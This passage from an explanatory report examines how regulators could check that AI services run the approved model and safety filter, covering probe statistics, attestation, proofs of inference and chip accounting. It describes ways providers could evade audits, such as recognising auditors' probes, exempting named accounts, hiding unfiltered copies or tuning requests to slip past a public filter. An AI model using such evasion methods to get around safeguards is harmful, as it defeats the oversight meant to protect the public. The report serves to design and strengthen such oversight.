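where z_i is the model's score for that token and T, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. If two tokens both score 10, the service picks each half the time at any temperature. Now suppose that a small change to the weights raises one score to 10.01. At T = 1, the odds are still almost even. At T = 0.001, they become e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, so the other token practically disappears. An auditor who used to get both tokens now gets only one.

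In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found such prompts for about three quarters of the 131 services they searched. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Hourly checks would have cost about 52 cents per service per year.

Neither method shows what has changed, because new weights, an edited system instruction and a different type of chip can all shift the answers. A legitimate update therefore looks like tampering unless the provider announces it. Only one of the eight changes clearly matched a public notice, in which the hosting company Together AI said it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to another. The earlier log-probability study found 37 suspected changes across 189 services. When the researchers asked four of the companies about some of these changes, two didn't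 reply and two declined to give details.

A dated public list of changes would let an auditor set aside the alarms that match an entry and ask the developer about the rest. A matching entry would explain why the model's answers changed, but the developer could have weakened a safeguard in the same release. The auditor would still have to test the safeguard again and record a new baseline for the model.

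### How many probes it takes to find a missing filter

To check a filter directly, the auditor sends probes, meaning requests that the filter should block. If the filter is off for a share f of traffic, and any probe that lands in that share would reveal it, then n independent probes find the gap with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 1% and n is 300, each probe has a 99% chance of missing the gap. The chance that all 300 miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding it.

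| Share of traffic with the filter off | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of queries needed is roughly 3 divided by f. A regulator could manage that many, but the estimate depends on assumptions that can easily fail.

The formula assumes that every probe landing in the gap reveals it. But the model may refuse a dangerous request without the classifier acting, and the auditor may not be able to tell this refusal from a block. If d is the chance that a probe landing in the gap reveals it, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − f·d)ⁿ. Without filters, Mythos 5 still avoided helping with about 97% of the harmful requests in Anthropic's broad test. With d at 3%, the chance of finding a 1% gap with 300 probes drops from 95% to about 9%. Visible block notices help a lot, because a refusal without one suggests that the classifier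 did not act.

The formula also assumes that a working filter would block every probe. If it normally misses 4% of them, about 12 of the 300 get through anyway, and a gap of 1% adds only about three more, which is well within normal variation. To find gaps, the auditor needs requests so blatant that a working filter practically never misses them.

To detect a raised threshold, she also needs a fixed set of less obvious harmful requests and a monthly record of how many the filter blocks. If someone raised the invented classifier's threshold from 0.30 to 0.60, about 48 more out of 300 such requests would get through, and she would almost certainly notice the change.

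Probes also have to be independent. In August and September 2025, a fault at Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers. InfoQ (2025) reports that the fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. By the formula, 18 suitable probes spread over that hour would have had a 95% chance of hitting it. But Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, notes that the routing was "sticky", so a session sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. If a filter were missing on 1% of servers and routing worked this way, 300 probes in one session would have about a 1% chance of finding the gap, the same as a single probe, while 300 probes spread over 30 sessions would have a 26% chance.

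Probes sent on a single afternoon have the same weakness, since a filter that is off for 1% of a month is off for only about seven hours.

### Accounts the auditor doesn't have

Suppose the nerve-agent filter is off only for a list of named accounts, which produce 1% of the traffic. For an auditor whose account isn't on the list, f is zero, so the chance of detection, 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, is zero however many probes the auditor sends. Opening thousands of new accounts wouldn't help either, because they wouldn't be on the list unless someone added them.

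An auditor can also miss ordinary changes by monitoring the wrong product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints about the coding tool to three changes in March and April 2026, one of which was a line in the system instructions limiting the length of answers. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the interface through which businesses connect their own software to the models, so an auditor who monitored only that interface would have seen no change. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and users' reports led the company to the causes.

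An auditor can reduce this blind spot by testing every product and subscription level, and by asking established customers to send probes from their own accounts. This should reveal accidental gaps, which affected customers have no reason to hide, but it won't reveal a secret exemption, because anyone who benefits from it is unlikely to volunteer.

She would need evidence from inside the service to rule that out, and customers can't get it by themselves. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 defences for AI services and found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without that provider's cooperation.

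### When the provider recognises the auditor

Even an auditor with the right kind of account can get misleading answers if the provider knows who she is. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Reuters investigation of Meta's public library of adverts. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search for scam adverts, then ran the same searches and deleted the scams that came up. The regulators saw fewer scams in the library, although Meta hadn't begun checking its advertisers systematically.

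An AI provider could do something similar by recognising a published set of test questions, a regulator's account, or an unusual pattern of requests, and applying its best safeguards only there. This lowers d in the formula above, to zero if the provider recognises every probe. It could also happen without intent to deceive, for example if staff give a regulator a specially prepared account that doesn't have a fault affecting everyone else.

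*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a platform can manipulate an audit more easily if it sees all the questions before answering any. To make this harder, an auditor can spread the questions over several weeks, mix them with ordinary requests, and reword them each time. Bruckner designed his tasks to be easy to reword, since there are many ways to ask for a random colour, but he has not yet tested how much rewording changes the fingerprints.

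Godinot and colleagues go further and use cryptography to hide which answers the auditor reads. The provider has to answer a much larger set of questions, and the auditor reads only a random selection of the answers. In their experiments on fairness audits, this often roughly doubled the chance of catching a provider that had altered its answers. The method would help the official less, because the provider would still know that the whole set belonged to an audit and could run the filter on all of it.

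For a filter, it is more useful to hide the audit from the company. The official could have several people open ordinary accounts, pay for them normally and send probes at different times. She could also send the same probes through her official audit account. If the filter consistently blocked more of them there, she would have good evidence that the company was treating auditors differently.

Unannounced tests are difficult to run when the subject is nerve agents, because the probes are requests that a responsible company watches for. The company may suspend the testers' accounts after a few attempts, which shows that its monitoring works but ends the test long before the three-hundredth probe. Testers would need legal permission in advance and enough accounts to send only a few probes from each.

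## Proving which model and safeguards are running

The official in the nerve-agent example needs evidence from inside the service to rule out a secret exemption or a specially prepared audit account. Remote attestation can supply some of it. A chip in the developer's server signs a statement identifying the software the server loaded, and she checks the statement on her own computer. She no longer has to take the developer's word for what that server is running, but she has to trust the company that made the chip.

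### From loading the code to checking the signature

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the chip encrypts and closes off from the rest of the machine, including the machine's owner. Suppose the official approved a package in March containing the model, the nerve-agent filter and their settings. In April she checks one server in four steps, much like those in Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which documents a system already in use:

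1. The server loads the package into the protected area. She has to trust the chip to keep the owner out, and the package to contain no back way in, such as a remote login for engineers.
2. The chip records a hash of what it loaded. It usually hashes only the lowest layers of software, which then check the next piece before starting it, and so on up to the application. She has to trust each piece to do its check, and the chain to reach everything that matters.
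3. She sends a number that she has just picked at random. The chip signs a statement containing that number and the hash. Without the number, the developer could keep sending her the statement from March. She has to trust the chip's maker to keep signing keys secret and to vouch only for genuine chips.
4. She checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hash with the published one. She has to trust whoever decided that the software behind the published hash was acceptable.

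If the filter's threshold is in a file that the chain in step 2 doesn't cover, an employee can change the threshold without changing the signed hash.

Step 4 is hard because a reviewer reads source code, while the chip hashes the finished program. To connect the two, someone has to rebuild the program from the source and get exactly the same hash. *OpenPcc* (2026), which compares several designs for private AI services, found that Google and Anthropic had published neither programs nor source code for theirs. Apple publishes its programs but only part of the source, so outsiders can confirm what is running but can't rebuild it. The result also depends on the verifier's rules for accepting chips. The prototype in *OpenPcc* accepts chips even when their maker lists their security software as out of date, though an inspector might reasonably reject them.

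A dishonest developer could also attest one server and answer from another. To prevent this, the server creates a pair of encryption keys inside the protected area, and the chip includes a hash of the public key in the signed statement. The official encrypts her question with the public key. Only the server that produced the statement has the matching private key, so no other server can read her question.

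The company under inspection should preferably not be the one that makes the chip. *OpenPcc* objects that Apple both runs its service and vouches for the hardware. *OpenPcc*'s own design relies on Intel and NVIDIA, so a developer would need a chip maker's help, or a flaw in the chip, to forge a statement. People who have physical access to a machine or can closely observe its timing may sometimes get past these protections. Meta notes that AMD considers some classes of attack outside the scope of its design, most prominently those that exploit side effects such as timing.

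Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a simpler method that needs no special chip. The provider signs a record linking each request to its answer, so a customer can tell if a reseller rewrote the request or cut the answer short. But Guan states that the signature doesn't prove which weights ran or that there was no hidden prompt. If the provider is lying, the signature only proves that the provider sent the answer.

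### An audit inside the protected area

A developer may not want to give an auditor its weights, and the auditor may not want to share its test questions, since the developer could train the model on them. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) address this by having both sides send their material to a protected area that neither can look into.

The protected area starts from public software, creates an encryption key and attests to both. The developer and the auditor check the attestation before they encrypt the model, the test program and the questions with that key. The test runs in a sandbox, a closed-off space that keeps a malicious model or test program from interfering with the rest, and only the score is released. The chip signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions, and the protected area publishes the statement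 in a public log.

When a user later connects to the service, a protected server fetches that statement and will not run if its model has a different hash. Each answer comes with another signed statement, which links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. If the model gave someone a recipe for the nerve agent, that person could prove to the official that the audited model wrote it and that the audit had missed something.

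The score is still only as good as the test. Schnabl and colleagues used 500 prompts from each of three standard tests of general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. None of these tests involved trying to restore a removed capability. Doing so would require fine-tuning the model inside the protected area, which would take much more computing.

The prototype had little memory, so it ran an eight-billion-weight Llama model compressed to 4 bits per weight. The compressed model scored 51.4% on the knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for a 16-bit version on ordinary hardware. The scheme allows a developer to audit a compressed copy and serve the full model, with a signed statement that the copy was made from the full model. That may be good enough for a test of general knowledge, but it is a poor basis for claiming that knowledge has been removed, because compression can bring back knowledge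 that unlearning had suppressed. The audited copy and the public model could therefore differ in whether they have that knowledge.

### What protected hardware costs

The prototype used Amazon's protected areas, which run on general-purpose processors. Most services run large models on graphics processors (GPUs), which are far faster at this work. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but the true figure seems to have been higher. Their figure matches the ratio between the prices they list for an unprotected general-purpose processor ($2.61 per 100,000 tokens) and a GPU ($0.12). The protected run cost $5.80, or about 48 times as much as the GPU. It was also over 100 times slower, at 1.84 tokens per second against 202.

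They expected protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. Newer measurements are much lower. *OpenPcc* ran another eight-billion-weight Llama model on an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with built-in protection, and compared it with the same service with the protection off. The median increase in the delay before the first token was 6.73%, and text generation after that was 3.78% slower. The delay increased most, by 28.9%, for a single short request, because there was little other work to mask the extra steps. Zhou and colleagues cite measurements on the same generation of GPUs showing overhead below 7% for most requests and close to zero for larger models and longer texts.

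Producing an attestation took about two seconds, but a customer can reuse it for five minutes. Spread over 100 requests, the delay averages 22 milliseconds per request, which nobody would notice.

Given these figures, cost is a weak objection for a model that fits on one GPU. But the largest commercial models need many GPUs, and Meta notes that the fast links between H100s carry data unencrypted. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt those links.

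### Proof that a filter ran

An attestation can cover a filter as well as a model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who offers an AI agent to the public and says that a well-known open-source filter checks its answers. The developer wants to keep the agent's instructions secret, and users want to know that the filter ran.

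Their solution is a public wrapper program that contains the filter and sits between the agent and the user. The protected area loads and hashes the wrapper, and only then loads the secret agent, which can reach the user only through the wrapper. For each answer the chip signs two values:

m = Hash(wrapper program), and d = Hash(x, r)

where x is the user's request and r is the answer. The user already has x and r, so she can compute d herself and compare. If the developer swapped the answer after the filter had approved it, the two values of d won't match. If the developer weakened the filter, m won't match the hash of the public version.

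Jin and colleagues tried to cheat the check by changing a line of the filter's code in 10 runs, a random byte of the signed statement in 100, and the answer in another 100. The check caught all 210 attempts. The protected service took 34% longer on average than an ordinary one, mostly because of encryption and the detour its network traffic takes. Renting the server cost about 18 times as much, but still only 19 cents an hour.

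One filter they ran, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of the unsafe content in a set of chat messages, and 41% of what it flagged was harmless. If 100 unsafe messages go through a filter like this, it will miss about 46. Each of those 46 will have a valid proof that the filter checked it, and the proofs would look the same if the filter caught 99 of the 100.

Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can test wordings on his own copy until one gets a harmful answer through, and then deliver that answer with a genuine proof. An agent that can run commands inside the protected area might also find a way around the filter, so Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the secret part to plain text instructions. They also warn developers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety.

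The experiment also ran both Llama Guard and the agent's own model outside the protected area. The wrapper sent the text to outside services and used their responses. The signed hash therefore covered the instruction to consult Llama Guard but not the weights that produced the verdict, so the user had to decide whether to trust those services.

The official would need both test results and an attestation. In March, she could have experts test the filter and record its hash along with the share of nerve-agent questions it missed. In April, an attestation with the same hash would show that the filter they tested had checked a particular request. The hash would match even if the filter had done poorly in March, because a hash identifies the filter but doesn't measure how well it works.

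### Keeping the evidence current

An attestation describes a server at one moment, and someone might restart the server with different software a minute later. The simplest remedy is to repeat the attestation often. Meta produces a new one for every connection and restarts its servers regularly. Its approvals also expire, after weeks for the basic system software and months for the AI models.

Meta publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours, and the signature on each list is valid for 24 hours. A server that kept showing an old list could therefore hide a withdrawal for about a day at most. If the hash covers the filter and someone is checking it, an operator could not secretly switch off the filter between two monthly inspections, because every connection made while it was off would fail the check.

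The developer could still approve and run a version without the filter, but a public log makes this hard to hide. The developer has to list the hash of every approved version, and users' software rejects any server whose hash isn't on the list. Nobody can remove an entry later without leaving evidence. Many logs achieve this with a Merkle tree, which hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash represents the whole list. As with a company's internal chained logs, changing an old entry changes the final hash.

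A log operator could cheat by keeping two logs and showing one to the official and the other to everybody else. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, point out that both logs could pass attestation, since both run the approved software. Readers can catch this by comparing what they see, or by relying on independent witnesses to compare it for them. Shiina and colleagues instead run the log in its own protected area, where it creates a secret key. The AI server's attestation includes the matching public key to identify the log it writes to, and users accept records only from that log.

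Their log records the data that an AI agent sends to outside services, but the same method could tie a server to one list of approved models. Across 723 tasks, logging added 0.44% to the time the agent took, and all 13,402 requests the agent sent out had a matching entry. Meta uses a simpler arrangement in which the internet company Cloudflare keeps the log as a plain list without a Merkle tree, so outsiders depend more on Cloudflare's honesty.

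### Checking a few layers at a time

Some devices can't fit a whole model into their protected area. On a phone it may hold only 10 to 32 megabytes, while even a small language model takes up hundreds. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, run the model in ordinary memory and have the protected area copy in a few randomly chosen layers at regular intervals and check those. The chance of missing a change is

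P(miss) = [C(L − t, k) ÷ C(L, k)]^r

where L is the number of layers, t is the number that someone has altered, k is the number checked in each round, and r is the number of rounds. C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to choose k things from n.

If one layer of a 32-layer model has been altered and each round checks four layers at random, a single round misses the altered layer with probability 28/32, or 0.875. Twenty rounds all miss it with probability 0.875²⁰, or about 7%. With a check every 100 tokens, the default in the paper, 20 rounds take 2,000 tokens of text. Reducing the risk to below 1% takes 35 rounds.

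Changes to more layers are detected faster. If four of 32 layers are altered, ten rounds miss the change only about 0.35% of the time, and if someone has fine-tuned every layer, the first round should catch it. But altering a single layer is still a realistic way to remove a safety measure. A developer that applied RMU to only one layer could undo the unlearning by restoring the old version of that layer.

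The formula assumes that checking an altered layer always exposes it. A hash would do that, but Zhang and colleagues use watermarks, which are hidden patterns that the maker trains into each layer's activations. When they fine-tuned four layers, all four failed the check, but a smaller edit might leave the watermark intact. They built the system for device makers who want to stop others from running unauthorised models on their hardware, and they assume the device's operating system is trustworthy. An inspector couldn't assume that if the developer controls the whole server.

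Checking samples slowed the model by only 8% to 9% on average, while running the whole model piece by piece in protected memory made each token take about five to seven times as long.

### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

The same kind of cryptographic proof that can verify an unlearning procedure can also verify a single answer, without relying on trust in a chip maker. In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the developer proves that the weights it committed to produce that answer from the prompt, without revealing the weights. Zhou and colleagues report that a system called zkLLM can generate each proof in under 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion weights.

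That is impressive for cryptography but slow for a chatbot. If every proof took the full 15 minutes and covered one answer, a service with a million answers a day would need over 10,000 machines just for the proofs. GLM-5.3 is also about 58 times as large as the biggest model in that range.

An inspector might not need a proof of every answer. The developer could commit to all of its answers as it gives them, and the inspector could later pick 300 at random and ask for proofs. If 1% of the answers came from a different model, 300 proofs would expose this about 95% of the time, as with probes for a missing filter. For a model that zkLLM can handle, 300 proofs would take at most 75 hours on one machine.

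A method called TOPLOC requires far less computation for each answer. The provider attaches a fingerprint to each answer, computed from the activations the model produced while generating it. The fingerprint is a hash that comes out similar for similar activations, whereas an ordinary hash would change with every small rounding difference between computers. According to Zhou and colleagues, TOPLOC tolerates harmless differences between machines but detects a changed model, a changed prompt or lower numerical precision.

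To check a fingerprint, the verifier must run the same model on the same text and compare the activations. This takes about as long as the model takes to read the text, so the method can in principle handle any model the verifier can run. But the verifier needs the weights and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions, whereas zkLLM could keep all of these secret or replace them with a commitment. TOPLOC therefore suits a customer who pays a company to host a published Llama model. Only someone with access to the weights, perhaps a regulator, could use it on a closed model.

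Both methods apply only to the model's answer, so neither shows that a separate filter ran. A filter is usually a smaller model, so a zero-knowledge proof for the filter alone may be more practical than one for the model it guards.

### Systems already in use

Apple runs the best-known attested AI service, Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone. 9to5Mac quotes the company's promise that devices will send data only to servers that can "cryptographically attest to running publicly listed software". Apple also promised to publish every version of the software it uses, so that researchers can inspect it and compare it with the log. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out special access for the company's own engineers, even during an outage, and forbids loading software later to create it. Apple has commissioned an independent audit of the system that sets up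 these servers.

The service no longer runs only on Apple's chips. Stan (2026) reports in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that the new Siri uses a custom version of Google's Gemini model and runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple extended its protections to Google's data centres. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, at least two independent vendors have to vouch for the software. This partly answers the objection that Apple vouches for itself.

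Meta uses a similar system to summarise WhatsApp messages and suggest replies. Eligible researchers can inspect the programs, but Meta keeps its models and system instructions private and publishes only their hashes. An outsider can therefore tell that the model has changed, but not what the new one will do. The hash would be enough for the official if her experts had tested the model it identifies, but of little use otherwise.

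Both companies also send requests through an outside relay that hides who is asking, so that nobody can steer one person to a compromised server. The same technique would make it harder for a provider to recognise an auditor and give her special treatment. The technique is easy to get wrong. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recounts that the security firm Trail of Bits found a flaw in Meta's version that let a malicious server identify users by giving each one a different encryption key. The essay adds that Apple had prevented this by publishing its keys in the log. Meta's software now fetches the keys from an outside company, Fastly.

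These services protect users from the company, so users want their phones to reject a server that fails the check. A nerve-agent filter protects other people from the user. Someone who wants the recipe would prefer a server without the filter, so they have no reason to insist on proof that it ran. The official or an auditor would have to do the checking, and the developer might not show them every server.

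OpenAI is working on private safety checks of this kind. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed automated checks that look for misuse across many related conversations. OpenAI's staff see only the type of problem and its severity, not the conversations. The August announcement explained how this protects customers' privacy but gave outsiders no way to confirm that the checks run. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* for using remote attestation in safety filters and lists software updates among the open problems.

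Updates complicate attestation because each one changes the hash. When Anthropic replaced its cybersecurity filter in June, an inspector relying on attestation would have had to approve the new version before her checks would pass again. If she had insisted on testing it first, the old, weaker filter would have stayed in service longer. She could instead have accepted any version the developer signed, but then the attestation would have shown only that the developer had approved the filter.

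## Checking that no unprotected copy runs elsewhere

An attestation from one server can be accurate while another server runs the same weights without the filter. Suppose the developer in the nerve-agent example serves the public from 400 machines. The official checks all of them, and every signed hash matches the package she approved in March. A 401st machine, which nobody has told her about, answers nerve-agent questions for a favoured customer. She can't learn of it from the other 400, because each chip signs a statement only about its own server.

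The International Atomic Energy Agency faces the same problem when it checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It checks whether a state's declarations are both correct and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, adapts that approach to AI.

### Why the search starts with chips

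The official could try to count copies of the weights, but a copy fits on a few disks and making one leaves the original unchanged. Training data and algorithms are just as easy to hide, and electricity has too many other uses. Large collections of AI chips are bulky and have few other uses, so Baker and colleagues propose accounting for the chips. An inspector would have to establish four things:

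1. The declared work happened as the developer declared it.
2. The declared work followed the rules, for example by using the approved filter.
3. The known chips did no other work on a large scale.
4. Nobody has a large hidden collection of chips.

A developer that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these is easiest to get around. If the inspector would catch 95% of violations of the first three but only 30% of hidden data centres, the developer can build a hidden data centre and face a 30% risk of being caught. A developer needs all four items to show that no unfiltered copy runs anywhere, but little more than the first to show that its public service ran as claimed.

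### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each a group of methods. Each layer could in principle cover all four items, so one can back up another.

The first layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Each chip would load only approved system software, which would sign a certificate stating each job's code, model and data. A developer might throw away the certificate for an unfiltered job, so the chip would also keep a count of certificates that nobody can lower. If the count is 5,000 and the developer hands over 4,999 certificates, the inspector knows one is missing. This layer would give the most detailed view of any, but it would fail if someone broke the chip's security. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind, and engineers often can't repair a flaw in finished hardware. Researchers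 still need software that recognises a model when the developer disguises it, and a way to check that a manufactured chip matches its published design. Chip makers would then have to adopt thoroughly tested security features.

The second layer puts separate devices called network taps on the cables. They record a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and the inspector checks whether it fits the declared work. This could expose a different model running in a known data centre. But a tap between servers misses whatever happens inside a server, and the inspector can't check encrypted traffic without the key. A tap recording 100 gigabytes a second would also fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Nobody had worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. Taps between individual chips would capture more, but engineers would have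 to redesign some of the most advanced parts of the machine to fit them.

The third layer is sensors that measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. The inspector uses their readings to estimate how much work the chips did, and reruns samples of the declared work to check that it was real. A large gap between the estimated and declared work suggests a hidden job. The estimate is rough, because chips use anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of their theoretical capacity, depending on the task. A developer could also pad a declared program with pointless steps to conceal other work. This layer needs tests for such padding, better predictions of the power a job should use, and enclosures that people can't open unnoticed.

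Taps and sensors can't detect a data centre that nobody has fitted them to, so each of these two layers needs a further method. One method is for inspectors to track samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, though this would be less reliable for chips already sold, which inspectors would have to trace afterwards. The other is to put servers in tamper-proof cases and have them block work that breaks the rules, wherever they are, but engineers still have to develop suitable cases.

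The remaining three layers rely on people. The fourth layer is whistleblowers, and large AI projects have many potential ones. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies send relevant staff on routine visits to an office that the inspectors control, so that an employee with something to report doesn't stand out. The fifth layer is interviews, which might catch employees whose stories don't agree, but some people lie well. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because they could be abused. The sixth layer is national intelligence agencies, which can look for hidden data centres without anyone's consent, although other countries may find their evidence hard to check. A small, loyal group could evade all three layers, and as AI takes over more engineering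 work, a violation may need fewer people.

Baker and colleagues put no total cost or timetable on any layer. They expect the layers based on people could start soonest, because these need little new technology. They calculate that replacing four million insecure H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps or sensors could instead be added to existing machines, but accurate measurement might take one device per chip, or millions in total. One device per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Research grants for one family of such devices came to only $4.1 million in 2024. Baker and colleagues conclude that people will probably be able to get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress.

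### One month's check from start to finish

Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips, and an inspector wants to check what they did in April.

1. The developer declares where the chips are and lists every job, with the weights, filter, settings, inputs and outputs. Meters confirm that the chips were busy all month, which makes 10,000 × 720 = 7.2 million chip-hours.
2. It keeps the records and sends the inspector a hash of each one, so that it can't alter them later.
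3. The inspector picks 300 records at random. As with probes for a missing filter, that is probably enough to include a false one if 1% are false.
4. The developer takes those records to a small trusted cluster. The inspector supplies and secures the machines, while the developer controls what information leaves the room. They run the same requests through the same weights and filter.
5. The inspector compares the results with the outputs in the records. A mismatch means a false record or a technical fault.

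Rerunning records can't expose a job that the developer left out, so the inspector also has to add up the declared work:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (a chip's theoretical operations per hour × the best achievable utilisation)

If each chip could in theory do 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and good engineers achieve 40% of that, then the 9.36 × 10²⁴ declared operations would take 6.5 million chip-hours. That leaves 0.7 million chip-hours unaccounted for, equal to about 970 chips working all month, which is enough for a substantial hidden service. But an honest developer whose engineers achieved only 36% would leave the same gap. The inspector could look at the chips' power patterns or help the developer improve its efficiency, but some margin of error will remain.

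### When honest reruns disagree

Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change a total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU does many additions at once and doesn't always combine the results in the same order. The tiny differences this causes can make the model choose a different word, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

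Baker and colleagues think developers can make reruns of a model reproduce its original answers exactly. The developer records the random numbers used to pick each word, and the inspector reruns whole batches, because in some models other customers' requests in a batch affect how the model processes each request. Both sides use the same rounding rules and whole-number arithmetic, where the order of additions doesn't matter if they handle overflow suitably. Hardware errors are rare enough to handle by repeating the computation.

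However, converting a model to whole numbers slightly changes its weights, so the official's experts would have to test the converted version, and the developer would have to serve it. If the inspector allows small differences instead, a dishonest developer can make changes small enough to pass.

If the inspector also distrusts the developer's make of chip, she could ask the developer to adapt its code to her own hardware. Emulating the developer's chip in software is another option, but it is practical only for very small samples. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

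### A design for rivals who trust no chip in common

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, starts from a harder case in which two rival states each assume that the other's government and companies are working together to cheat or steal secrets.

Simple taps that nobody can reprogram would hash the traffic on the data centre's cables. The inspector gets only signed hashes, while the developer keeps the traffic or a way to reproduce it. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the developer must feed the matching traffic into an evaluation system with no outside connection. This system outputs only an answer in an agreed format, such as whether an approved model was used for a forbidden purpose. Several devices from different suppliers compute the same results, so neither side has to trust any single chip.

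In the month's check above, the developer wrote the records and could leave one out. Here the taps generate the commitments, so the developer can't omit a request that crossed a tapped cable. The taps would still not detect a hidden cluster that uses other cables.

The draft proposes a system that is still being designed. The goal is to install it within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. That looks more plausible than replacing millions of chips because the design uses existing parts, but the system also needs guards, sensors and regular inspections.

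Its case for checking only samples is that a state wanting to stay in an agreement can't afford to be caught even once. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a state would lose 50 times as much from exposure as it stands to gain from cheating, any chance of exposure above 2% is enough to deter it. A thief who has signed no agreement may have much less to lose. The draft also warns that a cheater could blame a mismatch on a malfunction, so both sides need an agreed way to investigate mismatches before they accuse each other.

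### Chips that report their location or limit their own use

American legislators have focused on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop people smuggling advanced chips to China, would require a way to verify the chips' location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips as the options in the draft.

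A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a ping. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds must be within about 600 kilometres of the server. A smuggler could delay the reply but not speed it up. The chip also needs a secret key, or another device could reply in its place.

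The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia announced a related tool in December 2025, called Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres.

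The Chip Security Act's best route into law may be the annual defence bill. In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) covers the versions of the defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October.

Nvidia has meanwhile acted on its own. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November the company announced tighter export safeguards, days before its chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress about how its chips had reached China. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) adds that certain overseas cloud providers will have to verify where their Nvidia chips are.

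Knowing where chips are helps inspectors find hidden data centres, but a chip in an approved building can still run a model without its filter. Other proposals would therefore have chips limit their own use. In one, a chip slows down unless it regularly receives a signed licence, which the inspector grants only after seeing certificates for the chip's recent work. A hidden data centre would soon become useless if nobody could tamper with its chips, but engineers haven't yet found a way to prevent tampering. Another proposal would lock chips into small fixed groups that are impractical for training large models, but a group could still run any finished model that fits on it.

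### The copy that needs only twenty chips

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 20 H100s can hold the model. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, it would fit on about five. The 970 unexplained chips in the April check could run 48 of the 16-bit copies. Even if the inspector reduced the margin of error to 1%, it would still cover 100 chips, enough to run five copies.

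Baker and colleagues designed their layers for activities that use thousands of chips for months. They acknowledge that a leading model may be dangerous even at a smaller scale. A poisoner, for example, needs only one copy and a few good answers. Baker and colleagues doubt that sensors would detect such a small deployment, or that enough people would know about it for someone to reveal it. Certificates and taps might do better, because they can record individual jobs. A developer could also encrypt the weights so that only monitored chips can unlock them. A stolen file would then be useless elsewhere, unless the thief found an unencrypted copy or broke into a chip. Encryption can't help with models whose weights are already public.

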